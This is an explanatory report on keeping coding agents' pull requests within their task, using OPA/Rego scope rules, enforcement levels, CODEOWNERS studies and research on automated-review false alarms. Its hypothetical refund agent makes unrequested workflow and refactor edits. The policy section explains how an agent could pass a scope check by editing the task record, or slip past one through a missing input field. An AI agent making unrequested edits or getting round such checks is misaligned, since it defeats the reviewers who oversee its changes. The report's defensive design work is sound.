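```json
{
  "task": {
    "title": "Fix the rounding error in refunds",
    "paths": ["src/payments/refund.py", "tests/payments/test_refund.py"]
  }
}
```

The rule, in scope.rego, denies an edit to a workflow file unless the task record lists that file:

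```rego
package scope

deny contains message if {
    some file in input
    startswith(file.filename, ".github/workflows/")
    not listed(file.filename)
    message := sprintf("%s is not in the task record", [file.filename])
}

listed(path) if path in data.task.paths
```

In Rego, `input` means whatever the caller sent, here the list of changed files, and `data` means what OPA loaded, here the task record. OPA tries each file in the list and adds a message to the set `deny` for every file that meets all the conditions. The job runs the rule with this command:

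```
opa eval --format pretty -i changed_files.json -d scope.rego -d task.json "data.scope.deny"
```

OPA returns one message:

```
[
  ".github/workflows/deploy.yml is not in the task record"
]
```

If the task were to repair the deployment job and the record listed deploy.yml, the same edit would produce an empty list. A CODEOWNERS file or a push rule would treat the edit the same way in both cases.

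Without the `startswith` line, the rule would deny changes to any file missing from the record, so it would block all three out-of-scope edits and allow the fix and its test. This depends on somebody having written an accurate record before the work began. If the fix had needed a change to a helper in ledger.py, the rule would have denied that too.

### Testing a rule before using it

A team can test a policy without opening a pull request. This test checks that the rule denies an unlisted workflow file:

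```rego
package scope_test

import data.scope

test_unlisted_workflow_denied if {
    count(scope.deny) == 1
        with input as [{"filename": ".github/workflows/deploy.yml"}]
        with data.task.paths as ["src/payments/refund.py"]
}
```

The word `with` substitutes invented values for the real input and task record. The command `opa test .` runs every rule whose name starts with `test_`, and here it reports `PASS: 1/1`. The shop should add a second test in which the record does list deploy.yml, because a rule that denied every workflow edit would also pass the first test.

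According to Open Policy Agent's *Policy Testing*, the command also succeeds when it runs no tests at all, for example because someone misspelled a test's name. The `--fail-on-empty` option makes it fail instead.

### Why OPA leaves enforcement to the caller

OPA's message doesn't block the merge by itself. The job must turn it into a failed status check, and the shop must make that check required. With the option `--fail-defined`, the OPA command exits with an error whenever the query has a result, which makes the job fail. The query must then be `data.scope.deny[x]`, which looks up the members of the set. Plain `data.scope.deny` would fail every pull request, because even an empty set counts as a result.

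Keeping the decision separate lets many programs share the same rules. A program can run Open Policy Agent (OPA) from the command line or query it over HTTP, and a Go program can also include it as a library. The separation also makes rules easier to test, which is why OPA's *Pull Request Check Policies* recommends Rego over shell scripts. It adds that a team can review changes to its policies like any other code.

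The drawback is that the caller can mishandle a correct decision. The same page describes a policy that reads the list of changed files and chooses which tests to run, a pattern that the OPA project uses for its own pull requests. The sample script starts with every test switched on, described in a comment as a "safe fallback", then switches off any test for which OPA's answer is empty. But an OPA command that fails without printing anything also gives an empty answer, so the tests would be skipped, and the final summary job would pass because it accepts any result except a failure.

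The sample workflow also loads its policy from the pull request's own copy of the code, so an author can edit the rules, as with a Dangerfile. If the shop copied this setup, the refund agent could add deploy.yml to task.json and pass the check. Both the rule and the task record need to be stored where the agent can't change them.

### Configuration files, Terraform plans and Kubernetes clusters

Teams mostly use policy engines to check configuration, at several points between editing a file and running the software.

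The blog post *Enforcing Policy-as-Code Compliance in CI with OPA and Conftest* describes Conftest, a command-line tool that checks structured files, such as Kubernetes settings, against OPA rules. The shop could run it on deploy.yml to require, say, that every deployment job name an approved server. But Conftest checks the file's contents, not what changed from the previous version, so an unrequested edit would pass if the file still followed the rules.

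Terraform is a tool that creates servers and networks from text files. It can produce a plan of its changes before making them. *ARPACCINO* (Romeo, Arena and colleagues, 2025) converts such a plan to JSON and checks it against rules with OPA. One example rule allows only virtual machines with four processor cores. A plan can reveal effects that are hard to see in a diff. For example, a one-line edit to a shared setting might alter dozens of servers, and the plan would list them.

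Gatekeeper uses OPA's rules to check requests to create or change things in a Kubernetes cluster, the group of machines that runs the software. Google Cloud's *Apply custom Pod-level security policies using Gatekeeper* gives the example of a rule against privileged containers, which are packaged programs with unusually broad access to the machine they run on. Because Gatekeeper checks requests at the cluster, it can block a dangerous setting even if someone merged it without review. However, the request normally comes from a deployment job and contains nothing about the original task, so Gatekeeper couldn't check whether the refund task called for a privileged container.

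### Advisory, overridable and mandatory rules

A policy's enforcement level determines what happens when a change fails it. Sentinel, a policy engine from HashiCorp, the company behind Terraform, has three levels:

- **Advisory:** the change goes ahead, with a warning or a log entry.
- **Soft-mandatory:** the failure blocks the change unless someone with permission overrides it.
- **Hard-mandatory:** the failure always blocks the change. According to GlobalLogic, a software services company, this is the default, and the only way around it is to remove the policy.

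HashiCorp's *Enforcement Levels* explains that an operator sets the enforcement level when deploying a policy, so a team can change a warning into a block without rewriting the rule.

Gatekeeper's settings correspond only partly to Sentinel's:

| What happens when a rule fails | Sentinel | Gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|
| Log entry only | Advisory | `dryrun` |
| Warning | Advisory | `warn` |
| Block, with an override | Soft-mandatory | No direct equivalent |
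| Block | Hard-mandatory | `deny` (default) |

Soft-mandatory would suit the workflow rule, because a fix occasionally needs an unforeseen change to a deployment job. Unlike skipping a Danger rule by writing "#trivial", an override needs a person with the right permission. Sentinel's overrides also leave a record for auditors, according to KodeKloud, a training company. On GitHub, the shop could get a similar effect by requiring the check in a separate ruleset that only the platform team can bypass.

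Teams often run a new rule in log-only mode before enforcing it. Google Cloud's *Auditing using constraints* recommends testing new rules with `warn` or `dryrun`, since a badly configured rule can disrupt work. An example in Gatekeeper's documentation illustrates this risk with a trial rule that requires a particular label on every namespace (a named section of a cluster). One of the two violations it logs is for `gatekeeper-system`, the namespace where Gatekeeper itself normally runs.

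A rule's enforcement setting can also differ between stages. Gatekeeper's documentation describes a trial in which a rule blocks changes in pre-deployment testing but only warns at the cluster, where a wrong rejection would do more damage.

For the shop, a month in log-only mode would produce a list of flagged pull requests. The shop could estimate the rule's precision by checking which of these had out-of-scope edits. To estimate recall, it would also need to check a sample of the pull requests that the rule did not flag. The trial needs an end date, because a rule can easily stay in log-only mode permanently.

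### What open-source projects use policies for

Foalem, Khomh and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Policy-as-Code Adoption in Open-Source Software Projects*, studied 399 GitHub repositories that used at least one of nine policy tools. They started with 5,942 repositories and removed those with little sign of use or recent activity. The table shows six of the nine tools:

| Tool | Share of policy files | Share of projects |
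|---|---|---|
| OPA | 62% | 29% |
| Kyverno | 16% | 21% |
| Gatekeeper | 7% | 16% |
| Pulumi | 4% | 20% |
| Sentinel | 4% | 5% |
| Cloud Custodian | 3% | 16% |

OPA's share of files is much larger than its share of projects because the projects that use it average about 65 policy files each. A few large rule collections could account for much of this gap. The study covers only public code, so it may understate the use of tools that companies run mainly in private.

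Foalem and colleagues sampled 373 files to find out what the policies were for. A language model proposed a category for each, and researchers reviewed the results. Security accounted for 65.4% and compliance for 21.3%. Security policies included limits on who could use a resource and checks for unsafe settings, while compliance policies included requirements for labels and standard names. The other categories were workflow automation, deployment and cost. None of these categories concerns whether a code change stayed within its task.

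These figures show what people write policies about, but not how often the policies stop a bad change. Many of the policies may never have checked a real change, since 37% of the repositories were mainly documentation, tutorials or demonstrations.

### Bugs in the policies themselves

A policy is a program, so it can have bugs. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *RegoMender*, collected 1,159 Rego defects that developers had already fixed in public repositories. They don't estimate what share of policies are defective, but they do classify each defect by the first error it produced:

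| First error | Defects |
|---|---|
| Invalid syntax, including problems with newer Rego syntax | 348 |
| Wrong type of value or wrong arguments | 209 |
| Passes OPA's code check but fails its tests | 196 |
| Undefined reference or mismatched import | 162 |
| Wrongly bound variable | 93 |
| Missing field or unexpected input format | 81 |
| Conflicting or circular rules, or faulty defaults | 70 |

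Most of these would be obvious the first time someone ran OPA's code checker. The 196 defects in the third row, about 17%, are more worrying because the policy looks valid but makes the wrong decision. Their real share is probably higher. Zhang and colleagues kept a defect only if OPA's code checker or the project's tests exposed it, so they would have missed a wrong rule that had no suitable test.

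Rego's syntax has also changed. According to Open Policy Agent's *Upgrading to v1.0*, a rule that starts with `deny[msg] {`, as many older examples do, no longer compiles by default. The form `deny[msg] if {` does compile, but it creates a table of keys and values instead of a set of messages. A sample rule in the paper by Romeo and colleagues uses this form. A caller that read the values as messages would get `true` instead of an explanation.

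Missing fields can cause a more serious failure. When a rule refers to a field that doesn't exist, OPA normally treats the result as undefined and continues without an error. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a Kubernetes rule that requires three labels. If a request has only two of them, the rule denies it. If the request has no labels field at all, the condition is undefined, the rule adds nothing to `deny`, and the request goes through. The repaired rule treats a missing field as an empty list.

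The shop's rule has the same weakness. If the job sent each path under the name `path` instead of `filename`, OPA would find no value for `file.filename`, and the rule would allow every workflow edit. The unit test would still pass because its invented input uses the expected name. If the task record were missing, the rule would instead deny every workflow edit, because no file would count as listed.

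The shop can close the gap by denying any input that lacks the expected paths:

```rego
deny contains "The list of changed files is missing or malformed" if not valid_input

valid_input if {
    count(input) > 0
    every file in input { file.filename }
}
```

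## Do the named owners actually review the changes?

In popular open-source projects, the people named in an ownership file often have no recorded part in changes to their files. The main evidence comes from *Automated Code Review Assignments* (Lulla, Kula and Treude, 2025), a study of CODEOWNERS files on GitHub. The abstract of an earlier version stated that owners "tend to adhere to the rules". The current version is more cautious and warns that its figures measure whether owners took part in a change, not whether a project complied with an enforced policy.

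### Which projects have an ownership file

Lulla and colleagues started with the 10,000 most-starred repositories on GitHub. Only 675 (6.75%) had a CODEOWNERS file. Thirty of those files had errors that kept them from being read properly, leaving 645. Projects with a file had a median of 2,394 pull requests, compared with 621 in a random sample of projects without one.

The median ownership file had two rules, and 40% had only one. The asterisk that matches every file appeared in 410 of the 645 ownership files, and in 244 it was the only rule. In those 244 projects, all five files in the refund change would have had the same owner. Projects tended to assign owners to either at most 10% of their files or at least 90%.

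To study reviews, the researchers removed tutorials, demos and inactive projects, which left 562 repositories. They drew 222 of these at random and collected 844,492 pull requests. The data stops on 9 October 2024, so it mostly describes how people reviewed changes written by other people.

### What the 42%, 38% and 19% count

In one comparison, Lulla and colleagues took 81 repositories with low coverage (at most 10% of files) and 81 with high coverage (at least 90%). They examined one pull request from each to see whether any named owner had reviewed, approved or merged it.

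| What an owner did | Low coverage | High coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 30% | 26% |
| Approved | 27% | 26% |
| Merged | 22% | 40% |
| At least one of these | 38% | 42% |

Each percentage is a share of 81 repositories, so the difference between 42% and 38% is only 34 repositories against 31, which could easily be chance. The gap in merging looks more convincing (p = 0.027), but it nearly disappeared when the researchers checked all the eligible pull requests in their 222 repositories (p = 0.66).

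The last row also counts owners who merged a change without leaving a review. In the high-coverage group, an owner took part in 34 of the pull requests but reviewed only 21. The owners of the other 13 may well have read the diff before merging, but they left no review to show it. The rates of 26% and 30% are therefore better measures of owner review than 42% and 38%.

The 19% figure has a different denominator, which is all the pull requests in the dataset, so busy projects count for more. That denominator also seems to include changes that touched no owned file, where no owner had a reason to get involved.

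### Why wide coverage appears to increase involvement

After a project adopted CODEOWNERS, owners reviewed 26.3% of the pull requests that touched an owned file in high-coverage repositories and 24.0% in low-coverage ones. Across all pull requests, the gap was much wider, at 24.4% and 2.6%, because 93% of pull requests in the high-coverage group touched an owned file, compared with 11% in the low-coverage group.

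Multiplying the two rates accounts for nearly all of the difference:

- **High coverage:** 93% × 26.3% ≈ 24%
- **Low coverage:** 11% × 24.0% ≈ 3%

So wide coverage assigns owners to more changes, but they review about the same share of them. If the shop added an asterisk line, the lead developer would receive many more review requests, but nothing here suggests that they would respond to a larger share.

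### What the participation figures miss

The figures leave out most reviews by teams. GitHub doesn't reveal who belongs to a private team, so Lulla and colleagues couldn't tell when a team member had acted on the team's behalf. Two thirds of the eligible pull requests under the projects' latest ownership files changed only team-owned files, and they counted all of these as having no owner involved. The earlier version of the paper had described team-only entries as a small minority. Owners' real participation must be higher than the reported rates, possibly much higher.

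Suppose people from the payments and platform teams both reviewed the refund change, but the lead developer didn't. The lead developer is the only owner listed in the shop's ownership file as an individual rather than a team, so the study's method could have recorded that no owner was involved, even though two of the three owners had reviewed the change.

Pull requests where the file named an individual give a fairer figure. Among the 120 repositories with at least ten such pull requests, the median repository had an owner's approval on 41% of them. In 15 repositories, owners had approved at least 90%.

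Those 15 projects may have required owner approval, but the study can't confirm it. Naming an owner only requests a review; an administrator must turn on a separate setting to make approval compulsory. Outsiders can't see the older branch protection settings, and GitHub's public rulesets show only their current state. The 41% therefore mixes projects where owners had to approve changes with projects where they could ignore the request. It doesn't measure how well compulsory approval works and would be a poor forecast for a team that requires it.

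A review may be missing because the owner ignored the request, another maintainer dealt with the change first, or the name in the file is out of date. Lulla and colleagues looked at ten owners who weren't among their projects' 100 most frequent contributors. Three had made no commits, opened no pull requests and reviewed nothing between 2022 and 2024. Another had made 340 commits and reviewed 127 pull requests, so being outside the top 100 doesn't by itself make someone a bad choice of owner.

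The study's method overstates owner participation because it counts a single owner's action for the whole pull request, however many files and owners are involved. If the lead developer had reviewed the refund change, the study would have counted an owner as involved even if nobody from the platform team had opened deploy.yml, and the platform team's review is the one that matters most for checking scope.

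### What changed after projects adopted CODEOWNERS

Lulla and colleagues also tested whether reviewing changed when a project added the file. They used a regression discontinuity design, which compares the trend just before an event with the trend just after it. For each repository, they fitted one straight line to the data before adoption and another to the data after it. In symbols, this amounts to:

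*y* = β₀ + β₁*t* + β₂*D* + β₃*tD*

Here *y* is the outcome, such as the time taken to merge a pull request, and *t* is the time since adoption, which is negative beforehand. *D* is 0 before adoption and 1 after it. β₂ is the size of any sudden jump at adoption, and β₃ is the change in slope.

The change in slope, β₃, is easy to misread. If merge time grew by two hours a month before adoption and by one hour a month afterward, β₃ would be −1, and the researchers would say that merge time "decelerated", even though merges were still getting slower.

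The method assumes that nothing else important changed at the time of adoption. As with the review bots, that is doubtful, because a project may change several things at once. But the adoption dates were spread over several years, so a single outside event, such as the arrival of AI coding assistants, couldn't have produced a jump at adoption across all the projects.

The effect on merge time was weak. The slope of the trend decreased in 19.3% of repositories and increased in 13.0%, while roughly 65% showed no statistically significant change. Many of the changes were small. When the researchers raised their threshold for counting a change to 20 times its original level, the slope decreased in only 5.2% of repositories and increased in 2.1%. The earlier abstract's claim that owners contribute to a "smoother and faster" workflow is stronger than these results support.

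The evidence on workload is clearer. Lulla and colleagues counted every review and comment that people made in 139 repositories in the twelve months before and after each adopted CODEOWNERS. They compared the named owners with "contribution-based owners", who had written at least 5% of the lines in at least one file but weren't named in CODEOWNERS.

| Who did the reviewing | Share before | Share after |
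|---|---|---|
| Named owners | 20.4% | 25.3% |
| Contribution-based owners | 44.9% | 31.9% |
| Everyone else | 34.6% | 42.7% |

Total reviewing per pull request rose by only 2%, so the work mostly moved from other reviewers to the named owners. Owners' reviews and comments rose from about 1.3 to 1.7 per pull request, and their share of approvals and merges rose from 28.8% to 36.4%. In the earlier version, the researchers reported that owners approved and merged less after adoption, but the revised analysis reverses that finding.

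GitHub's automatic review requests probably account for some of this shift. But the largest gain was among people who were neither named owners nor contribution-based owners, and an ownership file doesn't explain why they would review more. That group may include some main contributors whom the researchers couldn't match to a GitHub account. Activity was also growing in many of these projects, and the researchers say they can't separate the effect of the requests from other changes that accompanied adoption.

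### Does ownership lead to fewer bugs?

Lulla and colleagues didn't measure whether owners' reviews caught bugs or unrequested edits. Older research links ownership to bugs, but it defines an owner as the person who made the most changes to a piece of code, whether or not an ownership file names them.

The best-known example is from 2011. Bird, Nagappan and colleagues, in *Don’t Touch My Code! Examining the Effects of Ownership on Software Quality*, studied Windows Vista and Windows 7. They examined binaries, the compiled programs and libraries that make up Windows, and called anyone who had made less than 5% of the changes to a binary a minor contributor. Wilson's review *Don't Touch My Code!* (2011) reproduces their main correlations with failures before and after release:

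| Measure | Vista, before | Vista, after | Windows 7, before | Windows 7, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of minor contributors | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Top contributor's share of changes | −0.49 | −0.49 | −0.29 | −0.02 |
| Size of the binary | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.26 |

These are rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A value of 0.93 means that binaries with more minor contributors nearly always had more failures. The post-release figures for Windows 7 are low partly because many binaries had no reported failures yet. Large binaries have more contributors and more bugs, but the link between minor contributors and failures remained after Bird and colleagues controlled for size and other known factors. They recommended reviewing changes made by minor contributors more closely.

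Results outside Microsoft are mixed. An earlier report, *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality* (Gall, Devanbu and colleagues, 2010), found a relationship between ownership and quality in Windows Vista, the programming tool Eclipse and the Firefox browser, although its strength varied. Foucault and colleagues later repeated the 2011 analysis on open-source projects and found a strong correlation in only half of them. They thought this was partly because a few very active contributors dominated some projects.

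In *Code Ownership and Software Quality*, Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka (2015) then tested the idea on Office, Office 365, Exchange and Windows. They looked at individual files and folders, since a team can't easily reorganise a whole binary to give it one owner. In every product, files tended to have fewer bug fixes when their main contributor had made a larger share of the changes, with correlations between −0.25 and −0.48. Files where nobody had made at least half the changes had six times as many bugs on average as files with a strong owner.

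Greiler and colleagues also trained a model to pick out files with at least one bug, using only ownership measures. Its median precision was 0.74 and its median recall 0.38, so most of the files it flagged had bugs, but it missed more than half of the buggy files. A comparison model based only on how often people had edited each file had a precision of 0.19.

None of this proves that weak ownership causes bugs. A file that many people need to edit may be badly designed or unusually central, and either could cause more bugs regardless of who owns it. Bugs could also increase the number of contributors, because more people edit the file to fix them. Greiler and colleagues reduced this second problem by excluding bug fixes from their ownership measures, and they got similar results when they included them.

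These results are also hard to apply to CODEOWNERS because the Microsoft studies concern people who had written much of the code, whereas Lulla and colleagues found that 79% of individually named owners weren't among their project's 100 most frequent contributors. A few projects with very long lists probably inflate that percentage, since the median repository named one individual and the average was 16. Even so, a named owner may lack the knowledge that might explain the Microsoft results.

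The interviews by Greiler and colleagues are more relevant to ownership files. The Office team discouraged strong individual ownership, and its engineers worked on many different files, but an expert in the area always heard about a change and approved it. The engineers worried about files that several people had unexpectedly been changing, not files they shared on purpose. Greiler and colleagues recommended giving those unexpectedly shared files an owner who would keep track of changes, for example through code review, but wouldn't have to make them all. CODEOWNERS does something close to this when approval is compulsory, but Greiler and colleagues hadn't yet tested whether their recommendation reduced bugs.

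## How often can automated warnings be wrong before people ignore them?

There is no single error rate at which people stop reading warnings. Google allows up to 10% of the warnings in code review to be wrong. At Facebook, engineers ignored nearly every warning from one tool, then acted on more than 70% once the company moved the warnings into code review, although the tool was no more accurate.

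Most of the evidence concerns static analysis tools, which look for likely bugs in code without running it. Like rule bots, they comment on proposed changes, and someone has to decide whether each comment matters.

### What Google counts as a false alarm

Google's Tricorder platform posts static analysis results as comments in code review. In *Tricorder*, Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues (2015) call a warning an effective false positive if the developer chooses not to act on it. This includes correct warnings, since a warning that changes nothing has only taken up time. If a tool wrongly reports a bug but the developer makes the suggested edit anyway because it makes the code clearer, the warning isn't an effective false positive.

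*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski et al., 2018) describes a correct warning that some developers thought was wrong. The check flagged calls that passed too many values to a text-formatting function. The function recognised only the placeholder `%s`, but developers were using others. About once a week, someone reported that the check had miscounted, but it was right every time. The reports stopped when the team rewrote the message to state that the function accepts only `%s`.

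The definition fits a scope check less well. Suppose a bot correctly warns that the refund task didn't call for the ledger refactor, but the developer likes the refactor and merges it. Google's definition would count that warning as an effective false positive, even though the developer might have been glad to know about the edit before accepting it.

### Google's limit of one in ten

Google sets its limit according to how much a wrong warning disrupts people. A check that stops code from compiling must produce no effective false positives, while a check that comments during code review must keep their rate below 10%. Google avoids showing non-blocking warnings during compilation because its developers ignored them.

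Before adding a check to Tricorder, its authors run it on existing code and inspect a sample of the results by hand. After that, they rely on buttons beside each comment. A reviewer can click "Please fix", an author can apply a suggested fix, and either can click "Not useful", which also offers a form for reporting a fault in the check. Sadowski and colleagues calculate:

not-useful rate = "Not useful" clicks ÷ ("Not useful" + "Please fix" + "Apply fix" clicks)

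A check that received 12 "Not useful" clicks, 70 "Please fix" and 18 "Apply fix" would have a "Not useful" rate of 12%. In 2015, a rate of 10% or more put a check on probation, and its author had to show progress. Above 25%, Google might switch the check off immediately. By 2018, the Tricorder team was disabling checks above 10% until their authors improved them, though it rarely had to remove one for good.

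One check shows why monitoring has to continue after launch. It looked for errors in Java documentation comments, and its author had got it off probation by reducing its "Not useful" rate to below 10%. In week 24 of 2014, a new bug caused a sharp rise in "Not useful" clicks. The author traced the fault using the click logs and developers' reports, and released a fix in week 33.

The rate of "Not useful" clicks across all of Tricorder was typically around 5% in late 2014, and the daily click counts for January 2018 give a rate of about 3%. These rates don't measure how many warnings developers ignored, because someone who ignores a warning usually clicks nothing. In 2015, Tricorder produced about 93,000 findings a day, of which 716 received a "Please fix" click and 48 a "Not useful" click. Most of the others were on lines the author hadn't changed, and Tricorder hid those by default. Google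 couldn't measure how many findings anyone saw.

The click counts also have an error in the other direction, because many developers fix a problem before a reviewer can click on it. Sadowski and colleagues call the clicks a good signal of "developer annoyance", which is a fair description.

The 10% limit is a convention. Sadowski and colleagues note that it matches the threshold used for other analysis platforms, but they didn't test whether developers would behave differently at 5% or 20%. The limit still gives Google a rule for when to remove a check, which a team might otherwise argue about.

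### The same analysis, shown at a different time

Facebook's Infer checks code for faults such as crashes and memory errors. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) describes how the company first ran it nightly on the whole codebase of its Android app. The Infer team read the results and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them. The team believed that fewer than 20% of the reports were false, yet the developers fixed almost none of the assigned issues.

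Facebook then ran Infer on each proposed change and posted the results in code review. The fix rate rose to over 70%, although the analysis and its false positive rate had not changed.

Facebook's developers gave two explanations. The first was that a nightly report interrupted their work, and they had to recall how other code worked before they could judge the report. During review, they were already thinking about the code in question. The second was that a nightly report might go to someone who had never worked on the faulty code, whereas a comment on a new change goes to its author.

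The nightly trial was small, and it also reported old problems, whereas in code review Infer normally reports only problems that the change introduces. An old problem may have survived because it rarely causes trouble. Similarly, developers in Google's surveys considered 74% of the issues they met while compiling to be real problems, but only 21% of those found in code already in the codebase.

Good timing doesn't rescue a tool that produces too many useless warnings. Google learned this from FindBugs, an analysis tool for Java that it tried to introduce in three ways:

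1. In 2006, it listed the results on a dashboard, which few people used because it was outside their normal work.
2. It then filed bug reports by hand. During a company-wide week of fixing in 2009, engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings. They filed bug reports for 44% but fixed only 16%.
3. It posted warnings in code review, as Facebook later did with Infer. Google dropped this system in 2011, partly because effective false positives had cost it developers' confidence.

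Infer's success doesn't fit Google's limit neatly either. If developers fixed a little over 70% of its reports, Google's definition would count the rest, nearly 30%, as effective false positives. The comparison is rough because Google's rate leaves out warnings that people silently ignore. Even so, developers can evidently tolerate a fair number of useless warnings if the others come at the right moment and concern serious bugs.

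Distefano and colleagues also accept more false alarms when missing a problem would be more harmful. Facebook sends security warnings about a proposed change to the security engineer on duty, who comments on the change if necessary. The shop could similarly send warnings about deploy.yml to a platform engineer, who would see all the false alarms but pass on only the warnings worth raising.

### Dependency bots and noise

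Some bots open their own pull requests instead of commenting on someone else's. A dependency-update bot watches for new versions of the libraries a project uses and proposes an edit to a file such as requirements.txt. For each proposal, a maintainer has to decide whether the new version is safe.

In *Can Automated Pull Requests Encourage Software Developers to Upgrade Out-of-Date Dependencies?*, Mirhosseini and Parnin (2017) studied 7,470 GitHub projects. Some received pull requests from a bot called Greenkeeper, and others displayed a badge showing whether their libraries were current. Projects with the pull requests upgraded 1.6 times as often as projects with neither, and projects with badges 1.4 times as often. The bot may have helped even though maintainers merged only about a third of its pull requests, but projects that install such a bot probably care more about upgrades to begin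 with. In a survey of 62 developers, the main worries were that an upgrade would break something, that its effects were hard to understand and that adapting to it would take work.

The merge rate was higher in a later study of Dependabot, GitHub's own bot. *On the Use of Dependabot Security Pull Requests* (Alfadel et al., 2021) reports that 2,904 JavaScript projects merged about 65% of its security updates, often within a day. When a project didn't merge one, the usual reason was that another change had already altered the same library's version, so counting unmerged pull requests is a poor way to measure false alarms. A security fix is also easier to justify than a routine upgrade, so the gap between 65% and a third doesn't show that Dependabot was the better bot.

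*Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (He et al., 2023) found that 11.3% of the 1,823 projects studied had dropped Dependabot for an alternative. One reason was the number of notifications, and projects that kept the bot tended to configure it to send fewer.

Wessel, Wiese and colleagues (2021) heard similar complaints when they interviewed 21 maintainers, contributors and bot developers for *Don't Disturb Me*. The central problem was noise from bots that wrote too much, commented too often or did things nobody had asked for. Even an accurate comment can be noise. If the shop's bot reposted its three warnings after every push, the repeats would be as accurate as the originals, but the developer would soon stop opening them.

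### How useful are AI reviewers' comments?

AI reviewers can comment on almost anything in a diff, so they can produce far more warnings than a bot with three rules. They are also common. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* (2026) reports that Copilot, the company's AI assistant, accounts for more than one in five code reviews on the site.

Independent results vary. *Automated Code Review in Practice* (Cihan et al., 2024) studied an AI review tool at the appliance maker Beko. Developers resolved 73.8% of the tool's comments, but the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes. The trend differed between projects, so the tool may not have caused all of the increase. Still, reading and answering even good comments takes time.

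*Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 22,000 comments from 16 AI review tools in 178 repositories. The share of comments that led to code changes varied widely between tools. Developers were more likely to change their code when comments were short, included a code snippet or came from a manually requested review. People who request a review presumably want one, so the last finding doesn't prove that automatic reviews have worse comments.

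The companies that sell these tools publish more flattering numbers. Anthropic says its engineers mark less than 1% of findings from Claude Code Review as incorrect (Help Net Security, *New Claude tool uses AI agents to find bugs in pull requests*, 2026). Like Google's click rate, this figure misses incorrect findings that engineers ignore instead of marking. Engineers have plenty of opportunity to skip some, since 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 lines receive findings, with an average of 7.5 issues. The figure also leaves out findings that are correct but trivial.

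GitHub's figures for Copilot concern whether its comments are right. At the end of November 2026, the company introduced reviews that combine several AI reviewers. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) gives its results for three versions:

| | Lite | Balanced | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 4 | 3, plus one that checks their findings | 8, plus one that checks their findings |
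| Estimated share of issues caught | 57% | 61% | 67% |
| Comments per review | Just over 1 | Just over 1 | About 2 |
| Median cost | $0.19 | $1.18 | $7.90 |

Balanced had the highest share of comments that pointed to real issues, at 75%, but the remaining quarter is still well above Google's limit. It leaves just over one comment per review, so a developer would see a mistaken comment only about once in every three or four reviews, which may be tolerable. Max catches more issues, but it leaves more comments and a smaller share of them are right. The comparison is imperfect because GitHub tested Max only on reviews inside GitHub and Microsoft, but tested the other two on outside projects as well.

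Copilot reduces false alarms in two ways. In Lite, it publishes a finding only if enough reviewers report it, so a real bug that only one reviewer noticed can go unreported. In the other two versions, an additional reviewer can read files outside the diff. In one case, a reviewer warned that an app could crash if a product was missing, but another file already handled missing products, which gave Copilot reason to drop the warning.

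GitHub also measures whether comments lead to changes, but it uses an AI model to judge this. In an earlier test of Lite, combining several runs into one review raised the share of comments that appeared to prompt a change by 8% compared with a single reviewer, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub’s ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test* (2026). The 8% is a relative increase, so the share could have gone from 25% to 27% or from 50% to 54%.

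People's own verdicts would be more informative. GitHub now lets them resolve a Copilot comment as "Addressed", "Won't fix" or "Incorrect". If a team resolved 100 comments, 70 as "Addressed", 20 as "Won't fix" and 10 as "Incorrect", the tool would have been wrong 10% of the time, but its effective false positive rate would be 30%. Google's single "Not useful" button combines incorrect comments, which call for better analysis, with comments about things people don't care about, which the tool should stop raising.

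All these measures become less reliable if an agent responds to the comments. Copilot can now automatically review pull requests that its own cloud agent opened. Developers show that a comment is useless by ignoring it, but an agent may act on it anyway. If the agent acted on every comment, the effective false positive rate would be zero even if some comments were useless. Acting on a comment can also make the code worse, as happened when the agent working on Astropy followed up a reviewer's question.

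### GitHub makes Copilot's review optional again

On 20 July 2026, GitHub fully released its Code Quality product. Switching it on for a repository also created a ruleset that requested a Copilot review of every pull request, including drafts, and again after each push. If the refund agent had opened a draft and then pushed four more commits one at a time, it would have received five reviews.

In August, GitHub stopped creating the ruleset and turned off those settings where teams hadn't edited it. GitHub said users wanted to choose whether to add a reviewer. It didn't report that the comments were inaccurate, and some users may have objected because the reviews counted towards their Copilot plans. The episode suggests that improving an automated reviewer's accuracy isn't enough to make users welcome it.

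GitHub's *Copilot code review* announcement describes a better arrangement, in which automatic reviews have their own rule and a team can use them without adding any conditions for merging. The team can decide whether to include drafts and later pushes. It might start with a single review when a pull request opens and add repeat reviews only on its most important branches.

### A required review cannot be false

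An automated warning can be mistaken because the code it flags may be fine. A rule that requires the platform team to review every workflow edit can't produce a false positive, since it only calls for a review, but those reviews still take up attention.

Suppose the shop's developers edit workflow files in 40 pull requests a month, and two of those edits are out of scope. If a bot flagged all 40 as out of scope, its precision would be 5%, and developers would soon learn to ignore it. A rule that sent all 40 to a platform engineer for review would never be wrong, but at ten minutes each, the reviews would take nearly seven hours a month, almost all of it spent on in-scope edits.

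Those hours may still be useful, because the engineer may catch a mistake in an edit that was in scope or learn how a deployment job has changed. So a team can't count every review without an objection as a false alarm, and it has no obvious equivalent of Google's 10% limit.

Fatigue is also harder to detect when reviews are required. Developers who are tired of warnings leave them unanswered, and a team can count those. A tired reviewer can't ignore a required review without holding up the merge, so the easiest response is to approve the change without reading it properly. In the records, that approval looks the same as a careful one. Local owners at Google fell into much the same habit with large-scale changes.

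One remedy is to require fewer human reviews. @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」* ("Still worn out by PRs?", 2026) summarises Anthropic's account of how the Claude Code team treats human attention as a scarce resource. An automatic classifier rates the risk of each change. Low-risk changes, such as edits to documentation, can merge without human approval if they pass automated review. Ordinary product changes need one approval, and the riskiest code needs two.

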